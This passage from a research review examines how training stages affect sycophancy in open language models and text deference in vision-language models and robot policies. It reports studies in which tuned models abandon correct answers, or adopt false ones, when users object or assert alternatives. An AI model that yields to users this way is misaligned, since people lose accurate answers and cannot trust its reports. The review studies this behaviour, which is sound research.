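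SmolLM3 also went through an extra stage between pretraining and supervised tuning, which trained it on examples of reasoning. After that stage its opinion score was 96.1% and its rebuttal score 24.5%. Supervised tuning then lowered opinion agreement to 91.8% and more than doubled yielding to rebuttals, to 53.4%. On both tests, supervised tuning moved the score in the opposite direction from the overall change since the base model. Anyone who compared only the base and tuned checkpoints would have got the effect of supervised tuning backwards. (Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem within a single tuning run, where reliance on the prompt rose and then fell.)

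The overall rebuttal scores also hide a difference between subjects:

| Model | Mathematics, base (%) | Mathematics, after supervised tuning (%) | Medicine, base (%) | Medicine, after supervised tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 86.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 76.8 | 46.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6 | 27.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

The fall comes entirely from mathematics. On medical questions, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 yielded much more often after tuning, while OLMo 3's small rise is within the margin of error. The mix of questions also changed, because the scores only include questions that the model answered correctly at first. Tülu 3's overall scores suggest that mathematics made up about a third of these questions for the base model and more than half after tuning. If the mix had stayed the same, Tülu 3's overall score would have risen from 59% to about 62% instead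 of falling to 50.9%.

The difference may arise because a model can check a mathematical claim by redoing the calculation, but has no similar way to check a medical claim backed by an invented citation. If so, a dispute about an image might resemble the mathematical case when the detail is easy to see and the medical case when it is not. Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and their models process only text.

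To look for a cause in the training data, they found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates answers siding with the user from answers opposing the user. They then scored training examples by how strongly they aligned with that direction. Supervised and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, but supervised tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised tuning.

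This part of the evidence is weak. One of the high-scoring datasets contains arithmetic problems, such as one about a Mr Johnson taking his children to a swimming pool. These problems contain no opinions for the model to agree with. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples often contain cheerful words and named people, so the direction may partly reflect tone.

Their results don't completely rule out an effect of preference training either. Within the preference data, the preferred responses scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones in all three families, which fits Shapira and colleagues' account of how preference training can favour agreement. Preference training could also have influenced the new models indirectly, because much of the supervised data they imitated came from stronger models that had already been through it.

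### How firmly a model holds its answer

These scores can change either because a claim influences the model more or because the model is less confident in its original answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to measure these two effects separately.

Let $\hat a$ be the answer a model gives on its own and $x$ another option, which a claim in the prompt supports. With $p_0$ for the probabilities before the claim appears, the firmness of the model's answer is

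$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x).$$

They measure the gap again with the claim $s$ in the prompt. The push is the amount by which the claim has reduced it:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s).$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as $\text{gap}_0$. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the claimed answer 20%. The gap is about 1.1, so a push of 2 changes the model's answer. If a tuned model gives the same two answers 98% and 0.5%, the gap is about 5.3, and the same push leaves the right answer well ahead. The tuned model looks more resistant even though the claim moved both models equally.

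Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open text-only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training, meaning everything from supervised tuning onwards, multiplied the lead of a model's first choice over its second by a factor of about 2 to 20, but raised accuracy much less. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the released models typically gave their answers a probability of 89% or more, though they were right only 57 to 71% of the time. The larger lead therefore makes models more resistant to corrections of their wrong answers as well as to false claims that contradict their right ones.

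They then varied who made the claim. A professor's statement moved every base model further than merely mentioning the option did, so some deference to claims in the prompt existed before tuning. They also tested whether tuning changed the order in which models ranked sources and wordings. The order was the same in 196 of 200 comparisons between base models and their released versions.

In the base models, a claim by the professor or the user moved the natural log-odds toward the claimed answer by about one unit more than a mere mention did. Post-training raised this difference to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the models built on Llama-3.1. Some tuning methods therefore do make a user's words more influential, but the tuned models also hold to their answers more firmly, which partly hides the increase.

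Merely mentioning an answer had a surprisingly large effect. "One of the listed options is B" contains no claim about which answer is correct, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. Some of what looks like belief in a claim may therefore be a response to seeing the answer named. Image tests could check for this with a passage that mentions broccoli without stating that it is on the pizza. The irrelevant Wikipedia passages that Deng and colleagues used don't test this, because they usually don't name the wrong answer.

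Post-training also taught some models to doubt text when the prompt includes a reason to. When a claim came from a stranger who is almost always wrong about such things, the base models gave it about as much weight as a mere mention. In a further test on larger Qwen2.5 models, the tuned versions with 14 to 72 billion parameters discounted the claim by 3.6 to 4.3 units when the researchers used the chat template.

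The chat template did not produce the main results. Giving base models the template used by their tuned versions changed the push by at most 1.3 units. Larger versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, with up to 72 billion parameters, also became much firmer after tuning.

### Giving way after answering

The results changed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues first used a bare objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. The released models gave up more than half of the least firmly held fifth of their correct answers, and between 6 and 52% of the most firmly held fifth, depending on the model.

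Supervised tuning was enough to produce this behaviour, but the effects of later stages differed between models. In Tülu 3, yielding was highest after supervised tuning and fell with preference training, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage. The theory of Shapira and colleagues allows for both results, since preference training can increase or reduce yielding.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models adopted the wrong answer on 12 to 52% of the questions they had got right when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct changed nearly all of even their firmest answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did.

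Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would keep a confident answer more often than an uncertain one. An objection may deserve more weight than an initial guess, since a user who has read the answer and still disagrees may know something the model doesn't. That could justify a larger effect on the model's answer, but not near-total deference at every level of certainty.

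The researchers read only a single answer letter and did not test models that reason before answering. They also excluded the OLMo-2 base model from the follow-up test because it stopped replying with a letter, which left three base models.

### How these results can all hold

The difference between influence and firmness could explain the results for the short false statements. If tuning made the models hold true facts more firmly, one false sentence about Messi might no longer change the answer, while a long passage repeating the falsehood still would. This is an inference, because *Rewired or Gated?* doesn't measure how firmly the models held each fact before the false statement appeared.

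Opinion questions are different because the model may have no firm answer of its own, so a user's stated view could decide the response even if its influence had grown only a little. This doesn't explain everything, because Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rose from 72.1 to 93.5%, yet Yao and colleagues found no comparable growth in the influence of factual claims. The opinion prompts include a description of the user, so tuned models may have learned to match an answer to a person, which is a different skill from weighing a claim.

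The two sycophancy studies also seem to disagree about base models. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up 59 to 78% of their correct answers when given a rebuttal, while Yao and colleagues found that they mostly kept them. But Yang and colleagues' rebuttals name a wrong answer and often add invented support, and half of them come before the question, in a fresh prompt. Yao and colleagues' finding comes from a bare objection, with no alternative answer or support. The results are closer when the tests are more alike. The Llama-3.1 base model, which both studies used, gave up 59% of its answers in Yang and colleagues' tests and about half in Yao and colleagues' when the user's reply named an alternative.

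The general claim that instruction tuning makes models believe what they read is poorly supported, since text-only base models already give weight to claims in the prompt and follow short false statements more often than tuned models do. The claim is better supported for conversation, where tuned models give up correct answers that their base models would have kept.

The same distinction applies to the image tests that involve a user. In V-FAT, the false premise is part of the question. Wang and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to alignment training, but in text-only models, the base model already showed that kind of deference. In CONTEXT-VQA, a user disputes an answer the model has already given, which is closer to the behaviour that post-training adds. Neither image study includes base models, so the parallel is only suggestive.

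### The missing comparison for images

In most of these text-only tests, the model is right to rely on memory, because the memorised fact is true and the statement is false. But when an image shows a purple frog and the caption calls it green, the caption matches the model's memory that frogs are usually green, so a tuned model could trust the caption less and still answer "green".

Some vision-language models also have no untuned version to compare. In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model like LLaVA needs the first training stage, in which only the connector between the image encoder and the language model learns from captions. Skipping this stage slightly improved overall performance and reduced training compute by 20 to 25%. A model trained this way has an untrained connector until instruction tuning begins, so no earlier checkpoint can describe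 a picture.

Researchers can instead vary the backbone. Karamcheti and colleagues reproduced LLaVA-1.5, whose backbone, Vicuna, is already instruction-tuned. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time, including whether to start from a base or an instruction-tuned language model. Holding everything else constant removes many of the differences that make finished products hard to compare.

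Even so, this comparison isolates only the effect of the backbone's earlier text tuning. It can't show what visual instruction tuning does, because both models then train on the same 665,000 multimodal tuning examples, which include some text-only conversations. If the two models behaved alike, visual instruction tuning could still be making both defer to text.

The benchmarks would also miss most text deference, because none of the 12 adds a false caption to the question. The closest are POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions about objects that may be absent, and Visual Spatial Reasoning, where the model judges whether a statement about positions is true. In both, the model's task is to check whether something is true, so a model could do well on them and still accept the same falsehood when a caption states it as fact.

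None of the studies in this section compares a vision-language model with its own base version on false captions. *Render Before Reading* compared base and tuned models, but only on competing commands. Newer models such as Qwen3-VL have a long multimodal pretraining stage, so a checkpoint from the end of that stage could serve as a base version, though an imperfect one because the pretraining already includes instruction data.

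A good test would measure firmness and push at each checkpoint, using the model's answer from the image alone as its original answer. Suppose that before tuning, the image alone makes "purple" three times as likely as "green", a gap of about 1.1, and the caption has a push of 2. The model answers "green". After tuning, the image alone makes "purple" 50 times as likely, a gap of about 3.9, and the caption has a push of 3. The model now answers "purple", even though the caption moves it 50% further than before. A developer would want both measurements, because counting answers would correctly show that tuning had reduced deference to text, while measuring push would correctly show that the caption had become more influential.

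The researchers would also need to include true captions, as Deng and colleagues did. They could repeat the test with the false claim in a follow-up message, since that is where tuning had its clearest effect in text-only models.

Even a well-run before-and-after comparison couldn't show whether the instruction-tuning claim or the agreeing-pairs claim is right, because ordinary tuning adds instructions and agreeing pairs together. Separating their effects requires training several models from the same starting point on different data.

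## Experiments that change the training data

Several groups have trained models from the same starting point on different data. Such experiments could help separate the claims that text deference comes from instruction tuning, from training pairs in which text and image agree, or from the volume of text in training. Most of the groups had other goals, such as reducing invented objects or making training cheaper. Only one of the studies below measured how often its models followed a caption that contradicted the image, so the others provide only indirect evidence about text deference.

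### Images that contain their own captions

LLaVA's image encoder is a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs from the web that others had used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They ran text-recognition software on the images and found writing in 54.6% of them, including posters, book covers, advertisements and slides. About 15% of all caption words appeared exactly in the image, or 30% allowing for small recognition errors.

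A caption that repeats the writing gives CLIP an easy way to do its training task. In each step the model receives a batch of $n$ pairs and has to pick out the right caption for every image. If $s_{ij}$ is its similarity score for image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}}},$$

and a matching term does the same for captions. Suppose a photograph has the words "green tree frog" printed under the animal, and the caption is also "green tree frog". A model that recognises the letters can find this caption among thousands of others without knowing what a frog looks like. Its loss on the pair is then close to zero, so the pair gives it little further reason to learn about frogs. Only a pair in which the writing is misleading, such as a purple frog labelled "green frog" and captioned "purple frog", would penalise the shortcut.

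The way the data was collected made it more common for captions to repeat words shown in the image. LAION-2B kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored at 0.28 or higher. When Lin and colleagues painted over the words that an image shared with its caption, the average score fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over randomly chosen areas of similar shape. A drop of 0.035, the difference between those averages, would push a pair that had scored 0.30 below the cut-off, so some pairs probably survived because of their writing. In CC12M, a smaller collection built without CLIP, only 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the image.

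To measure the effect on training, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of three million pairs, using the same settings each time. The table shows how well one type of network then classified ImageNet photographs without being specifically trained on those categories.

| Training subset | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 20.4 |
| Images without writing | 22.8 |
| Images with writing | 7.1 |
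| Images with writing, none of it in the caption | 19.3 |
| At least 30% of the caption's words written in the image | 3.1 |
| All of the caption's words written in the image | 1.2 |

Text in the images did little harm by itself, since accuracy was 19.3% when every image contained text but no caption repeated it. Accuracy fell when the captions overlapped with that text. But captions in the high-overlap subsets also tended to be shorter, so some of the loss may come from captions that described less of the picture.

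The models that learned from images with writing were better at matching a picture of a word to the word itself. Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, when they pretrained it on the subsets and then fine-tuned it for each task. Pretraining on fully overlapping captions instead of random pairs raised accuracy on questions about writing from 15.4% to 18.5%, but lowered accuracy on questions about ordinary photographs from 71.1% to 66.2%. The difference remained after ten passes through the fine-tuning data, which suggests that later training doesn't necessarily undo what a model learns from overlapping captions.

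As a possible remedy, they also trained a CLIP model on the 107 million pairs left after removing every image with detected writing and filtering the rest for quality. Its average similarity between a picture of a word and the same word typed as text was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model and 66.6% for OpenCLIP. Those models were trained on about four and twenty times as many pairs, respectively, so it is unclear how much removing the writing affected accuracy.

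These experiments test the mechanism behind the agreeing-pairs claim, because the subsets differ mainly in how often two sources of the same information agree. They don't test the other two claims, since CLIP isn't trained to follow instructions and the subsets don't vary the amount of text-only data. They also don't test what the models do when text and image conflict. Earlier work found that writing can dominate what CLIP recognises, as it did for most of the newer models that saw the cat drawing labelled "DOG", but neither result comes from comparing encoders trained on different captions. Showing mislabelled drawings to models trained on the high-overlap and no-overlap subsets would provide that comparison. The result would apply only to words inside the image, because a caption typed into the prompt never passes through the image encoder.

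### Instructions with only true premises

For typed text, the closest counterpart is a set of instructions that mentions only what is in the picture. Hu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *CIEM* (2023) that the instruction data of the time contained only such positive examples, and that models trained on it tend to answer "yes" whatever the image shows.

If every yes-or-no question in the training set describes its image correctly, a model can reach zero loss by always answering "yes", without using the image. If half the questions describe their images incorrectly, and their wording doesn't indicate which, the model can't reduce its average loss below $\log 2$ (about 0.69) without using the image. It reaches that loss by assigning 50% probability to each answer.

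Hu and colleagues produced such a balanced set automatically by giving ChatGPT human-written captions of photographs and asking it for two kinds of question. The first kind asks about an object, attribute or action mentioned in the caption, so the answer is "yes". The second asks about something similar to what the caption mentions, or commonly found alongside it, and the answer is "no". For a picture of a grey cat, the second kind might ask about a black one. Reviewers found errors in 4.6% of the 78,120 test questions, often because a caption had left something out. One caption described people flying kites in a green field but omitted the buildings behind them, so ChatGPT gave "no" as the answer to whether there were any buildings.

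On the corrected questions, LLaVA said "yes" to 95.6% of the true ones and 79.2% of the false ones. MiniGPT-4 did nearly as badly, with 94.1% and 67.5%. BLIP-2 said "yes" to only 14.6% of the false questions, but it also missed about a third of the true ones. Hu and colleagues describe both MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 as models without explicit training on multimodal instructions, yet only MiniGPT-4 leans heavily towards "yes". A lack of negative examples in visual instruction data can't explain that difference.

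Their training experiment is more informative. It further trains InstructBLIP, an instruction-tuned model, on either LLaVA's instruction data or 1.5 million true-or-false questions about 110,000 images. In one version, the answers also explain what the image shows.

| Backbone | Further training | "Yes" to true questions (%) | "No" to false questions (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 93.4 | 66.2 | 79.9 |
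| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA's data | 93.9 | 61.9 | 78.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | True and false questions, short answers | 44.2 | 96.9 | 70.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | True and false questions, explained answers | 87.9 | 84.7 | 86.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | None | 93.3 | 53.7 | 73.7 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | LLaVA's data | 93.8 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | True and false questions, short answers | 86.5 | 77.4 | 82.0 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | True and false questions, explained answers | 91.8 | 74.5 | 83.3 |

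LLaVA's data made the models slightly worse at rejecting false questions, by 4.3 and 1.5 points, so most of their tendency to say "yes" existed before they were trained on it. The set with false questions improved rejection by a much larger margin, but with short answers it made the Vicuna model deny more than half of the true questions. That model seems to have switched from saying "yes" by default to saying "no". Adding explanations to the answers largely prevented this, perhaps because an explanation has to mention what is in the picture.

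This supports a narrow form of the agreeing-pairs claim, with some reservations. The false questions came with a much larger dataset than LLaVA's and a different format. The test questions also came from the same procedure as the training questions, so the models had been trained on this kind of question. Accuracy on VQAv2, which has more varied questions, was no better. For the Vicuna model it fell from 76.6% to 74.4%, about as much as with LLaVA's data. Wrongly answering "yes" to a question such as "Is there a black cat?" is a related fault, but the question makes no claim about the cat, so the error doesn't show that the model would follow a caption describing the cat as black.

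*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* comes closer to text deference, because its negative instructions can contain false premises. GPT-4 writes three kinds, which mention an absent object or activity, give a real object the wrong attribute, or alter a piece of knowledge in the instruction. The first two kinds are conflicting pairs. The paper argues that models say "yes" to follow the instruction instead of answering faithfully, which combines the instruction-tuning claim with the agreeing-pairs claim. Its remedy keeps the instruction format but makes some premises false, so it mainly addresses the agreeing-pairs claim.

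A 2024 survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, repeats the diagnosis that mostly positive data leads models to answer "yes" consistently. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) says the negative examples can teach models to respond "No" to misleading instructions. Hu and colleagues' Vicuna result is a reason for caution, since a model can learn to say "no" more often without getting better at telling when it should. A test must also include true premises to rule this out. Both studies train models that can already answer questions about images, so an improvement would show that negative examples can correct the habit of answering "yes", but not where the habit came from.

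### More text in the tuning data

Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the text-volume claim. In *MLAN*, they varied the share of text-only data during instruction tuning to find out whether cheap text examples could replace expensive image examples.

They built two models in the style of LLaVA on the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and first trained only the connector, using captions. Every instruction-tuning run used 186,000 examples from the same two sources, one with over 1,600 text-only tasks and one with 187 visual tasks. Text-only examples made up 6% of the mixture in one run, 25% in another and 75% in a third. The 6% share matches that of LLaVA-1.5 and the models of Karamcheti and colleagues.

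| Backbone | Text-only share (%) | Average on vision benchmarks | POPE | Average on text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 57.53 | 80.10 | 58.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | 58.57 | 81.90 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75 | 59.13 | 83.17 | 64.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 59.49 | 79.90 | 65.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 62.58 | 82.57 | 67.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 62.25 | 81.84 | 71.57 |

Across 12 benchmarks, the text-heavy mixture matched or beat the vision-heavy ones on average. It also used about half as many training tokens as the 6% mixture (60 million versus 117 million), because each image uses 576 tokens. In runs with the smaller model that varied the mixture in finer steps, the vision average rose sharply once an eighth of the examples were text-only, then peaked and declined slightly as the text-only share grew. Some images were still necessary, since the smaller model averaged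 46.95 on the vision benchmarks after text-only tuning, compared with 57.61 when all the examples had images.

The study didn't measure whether models trust text over images, because none of its benchmarks pairs an image with a false caption. The closest is POPE, which includes questions about absent objects. The 75% mixture did better on it than the 6% mixture with both backbones, which is mild evidence against the idea that text-heavy tuning makes a model neglect the image. Tu and colleagues also point out that scores on some visual benchmarks fall only about 5% when the model gets no image, so a model that had come to rely more on text might lose little on them.

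The study tests only part of the text-volume claim, because it leaves the backbone's pretraining unchanged. If pretraining supplied even one trillion tokens of text, that would be over 8,000 times as much as the largest of these tuning sets, so raising the text-only portion of the mixture from 6% to 75% would hardly change text's share of all the training data.

When Tu and colleagues replaced the base Llama-3.2-3B with its instruction-tuned version and kept the text-heavy mixture, the vision average rose from 59.13 to 60.98 and the text average from 64.50 to 67.74. The earlier text tuning therefore did no apparent harm to ordinary visual performance, but these scores don't measure whether it changed how much the model relied on captions.

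### Training the model to write the instruction

*Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* leaves the data alone and changes the training objective, so that a model pays for ignoring the image even when the instruction gives the response away. For an image $X_V$, an instruction $X_I$ of $L_I$ tokens and a response $X_A$ of $L_A$ tokens, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L_I} \log p_\theta(X_{I,i} \mid X_V, X_{I,<i}) \; - \; \sum_{i=1}^{L_A} \log p_\theta(X_{A,i} \mid X_V, X_I, X_{A,<i}).$$

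The first sum rewards the model for predicting the instruction from the image, and the second is the ordinary loss. A photograph of a frog makes "What colour is the frog?" more likely than "What colour is the bus?", and a model that ignores the photograph can't predict which is more likely. The method leaves out stock phrases, such as common requests for a particular answer format, because the image doesn't help predict them.

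To check whether the image mattered more after this training, the paper measures its visual contribution,

$$\text{VC} = \log p_\theta(X_A \mid X_V, X_I) - \log p_\theta(X_A \mid \varnothing, X_I),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for random noise in place of the image. The measure was 9% higher with the new loss than with the ordinary one. The researchers also compared the two losses on five models and 16 benchmarks. Overall scores rose by 5.6 to 8.5% in relative terms, but unevenly. Captioning improved by 11.5 to 17.6% and general question answering by only 0.2 to 1.5%. On MMHAL-Bench, a test of invented content, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with hallucinations fell from 68% to 53%. On POPE's hardest questions its accuracy barely moved, from 85.17% to 85.60%.

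The gain depended on the type of tuning data, in a way that fits the explanation. A smaller model trained mainly on question-and-answer data, where the questions contain a lot of information about the image, had a relative gain of 21% across four benchmarks. There was almost no gain with data on locating objects, where the instructions are templates and coordinates.

The only evidence about misleading text is one example, in which LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't follow a false suggestion in the instruction after the new training but followed it after ordinary training. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. There is reason to doubt that the method would help much with false premises, because it still trains on images and instructions that agree. The model learns which instructions usually go with an image, so it might assign a low probability to "Why is the frog green?" beside a purple frog,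 but no training example shows how to answer. The result supports one part of the instruction-tuning claim, that the usual objective leads models to underuse images, but the study doesn't test whether this underuse makes them follow false text.

### Training only where the image helps

Lee and Hwang (2026) share this suspicion, but in *Focusing Where Vision Matters* they change which examples and words count in training. They also ran a test with contradictory captions, so their evidence is the most direct here.

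Their score, visual information gain, compares a model's perplexity on a response with and without the image. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means that the model finds the response easier to predict. For a question $Q$, an image $I$ and a response $A$,

$$\text{VIG} = \log \frac{\text{PPL}(A \mid Q)}{\text{PPL}(A \mid Q, I)} = \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q) - \mathcal{L}(A \mid Q, I).$$

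In place of a missing image the model receives a heavily blurred one. The score is an average over the $T$ tokens of the response, so each token has its own:

$$\text{VIG}_t = -\log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t}, Q) + \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t}, Q, I).$$

This measure is close to the visual contribution above, but it averages over tokens and uses blur instead of noise. The larger difference is that Lee and Hwang compute it before instruction tuning and use it to choose what to train on.

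One of their examples is the response "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl." With a matching photograph the score is 0.923, so the image cuts perplexity by a factor of 2.5. With a cat of another colour the score is 0.409. A photograph of a dog makes the sentence harder to predict, so the score is −0.520. Scores for single words vary much more. An instance of "white" in LLaVA-1.5's tuning data scored 3.59, so the image made it about 36 times as probable, while "of" scored 0.01.

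Lee and Hwang rank the examples that have images and keep the top 70%. In the responses they keep, only tokens that score at least as high as the lowest-ranked kept example count towards the loss. The other tokens stay in the input, so the model still reads whole sentences. This reduces the number of tokens that count from 58.6 million to 38.5 million for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and to 12.1 million for the 13-billion-parameter version.

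The paper describes this as training on visually informative words, but the smaller model's threshold is −0.021, low enough to keep a word like "of", which scores 0.01. For that model, the procedure mainly removes tokens that the image made harder to predict, along with whole examples of that kind. The larger model's threshold is stricter, at 0.046.

The test with misleading text used contradictory descriptions of VQAv2 images, following Deng and colleagues. Each pair of models in the table differs only in whether instruction tuning used the selection. ShareGPT4V is a model related to LLaVA but trained with more detailed captions.

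| Model | Accuracy with contradictory text, ordinary tuning (%) | Accuracy with contradictory text, selective tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.1 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.8 | 42.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 30.5 | 39.3 |

Without the misleading text, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was nearly the same after ordinary tuning (77.9%) and selective tuning (78.2%). Contradictory text lowered accuracy by 45.8 points after ordinary tuning and 35.9 points after selective tuning, so selective tuning reduced the drop by about a fifth. Contrastive decoding, which leaves training unchanged and adjusts the model's outputs by comparing predictions with and without clear visual input, raised accuracy with contradictory text only to 33.5%.

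Deference to text fell even though Lee and Hwang added no false captions, so a shortage of conflicting pairs can't be the whole explanation. The simple two-source model allows for this, since agreeing data don't determine the weights and a training change that strengthens the use of the image can shift them. The large damage that remains is consistent with the agreeing-pairs claim but could have other causes.

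The ordinary LLaVA-1.5 results also count against one version of the text-volume claim, that severe text deference requires heavy text-only tuning. Only about 40,000 of that model's 665,000 tuning examples are text-only, yet contradictory text reduced its accuracy by more than half. The much larger volume of text in the backbone's pretraining could still be a cause.

The result is ambiguous about whether instruction tuning makes models trust text over images. Selective tuning removes examples in which the image is of little use, so the result supports the explanation that a model learns to neglect the image when the instruction is enough. But selective tuning also reduces the total amount of instruction tuning, because a third fewer tokens count towards the loss. If instruction tuning itself caused deference to text, dropping tokens at random might reduce it too. Lee and Hwang trained a model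 on a random 70% of the examples and tested it on other benchmarks, but not with contradictory text, and they did not train one with randomly dropped tokens. The selection also changes the mix of tasks, keeping 98.4% of one set of questions about writing on book covers but only 44.2% of GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes.

Some of the supporting results are less consistent than the paper suggests. It states that selecting examples without selecting tokens beats ordinary training on all four benchmarks compared, but in its own figures, accuracy on one of them, MMBench, falls from 65.46% to 57.56%. The hallucination rate for the random subset also differs between two versions of the same comparison, at 74.49% in one and 71.33% in the other. Differences of a few points between these runs may therefore mean little, although the gains under contradictory text are larger and appear in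 all three models.

A model could also improve on this test by ignoring every caption, or by becoming more confident in what it sees while the caption influences it as much as before. Lee and Hwang's models did about as well as before on ordinary text-only benchmarks, so they could still read. Testing whether they still used correct captions would require the matching passages from Deng and colleagues' test, which Lee and Hwang don't report using.

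## Robot policies that ignore instructions and follow the scene

A robot policy takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on demonstrations, each pairing a recording of a robot doing a task with a sentence such as "open the drawer". The sentence and the scene nearly always agree, as captions and images do in ordinary tuning data. But in robot data the text is often the redundant one of the two, because the task is obvious from a scene with a closed drawer and little else.

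Robot policies are therefore a useful test of why multimodal models defer to text. If the deference came simply from a backbone that learned from far more text than images, or from training to follow instructions, policies should depend heavily on their instructions. If models neglect whichever source of information the training data make redundant, policies should neglect their instructions when the scene already indicates the task.

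### What a policy loses by ignoring its instruction

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) express this argument mathematically in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. Their premise is that each demonstration has many video frames but only one instruction, so robot data vary much less in language than in images and movements.

Let $v$ be the camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Training penalises a policy by the negative log-probability it gives to the demonstrated action. The lowest average penalty any policy can reach is a conditional entropy, meaning the uncertainty about the action that its inputs leave open. This is $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ for a policy that uses both inputs and $H(a \mid v)$ for one that uses only the image. Ignoring the instruction therefore costs

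$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) = I(a; \ell \mid v),$$

which is the mutual information between action and instruction, given the image. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity also measures how much the action reveals about the instruction:

$$I(a; \ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a).$$

The last term can't be negative, so the cost is at most $H(\ell \mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the image. If that uncertainty is no larger than a small number $\epsilon$, then

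$$H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(a \mid v) \;\le\; H(a \mid v, \ell) + \epsilon .$$

Suppose every demonstration in one kitchen scene has the instruction "open the drawer". Then $H(\ell \mid v)$ is zero, and ignoring language adds nothing to a policy's loss. In another scene, four tasks are equally likely, so $H(\ell \mid v)$ is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. If the four tasks require clearly different movements, a policy that ignores language can do no better than give each one a probability of one quarter, which adds the full 2 bits to its loss.

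The added loss from ignoring the instruction is smaller when averaged over a whole demonstration, because the image shows which task is under way once the arm is moving towards the stove. If all four tasks are still possible only in the first 10 of 100 frames, the average added loss is at most 0.2 bits per frame. But those first frames determine which task the robot does.

Xu and colleagues conclude that this shortcut causes training to produce a policy that uses only the image, but the bound shows only that such a policy would fit the data almost as well. When $\epsilon$ is zero, a policy that relies on the instruction may fit equally well. As in the two-source example, data in which the sources always agree don't determine which source the policy learns to use. Xu and colleagues add that the image-only policy is simpler, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

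Their remedy is to train an image-only policy, freeze it, and then train a smaller component that adjusts the policy's actions to the instruction. They argue that the instruction provides this component with at most $\epsilon$ information about the action, because the component works from a compressed version of the image. This does not hold in general, because if compression discards the detail that revealed the task, the instruction becomes informative again. That may be one way the method helps.

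### Policies trained without any instruction

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions contribute by training policies with and without them. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the policy trained with them. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

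| LIBERO suite | Success, trained without instructions (%) | Success, trained with instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (tasks differ in where objects start) | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object (tasks differ in the objects present) | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long (longer tasks) | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal (ten tasks share one scene) | 9.8 | 97.4 |

On the Goal suite, the policy without instructions did about as well as guessing among ten tasks. On the other three suites, it could usually infer the task from the scene.

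These results show that most of the tests don't require the instruction, but not that ordinary policies ignore it. A third comparison suggests that they sometimes use it. Lian and colleagues trained policies on recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary policy built on the same framework had a 55.2% success rate. Lian and colleagues treat the near-zero score as their key evidence for a visual shortcut. But an ordinary policy that had learned the same shortcut from the same recordings should also have failed, so this one was probably getting some information from the instructions.

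LangForce tries to increase this contribution by rewarding actions that make the instruction easier to predict. The reward is based on

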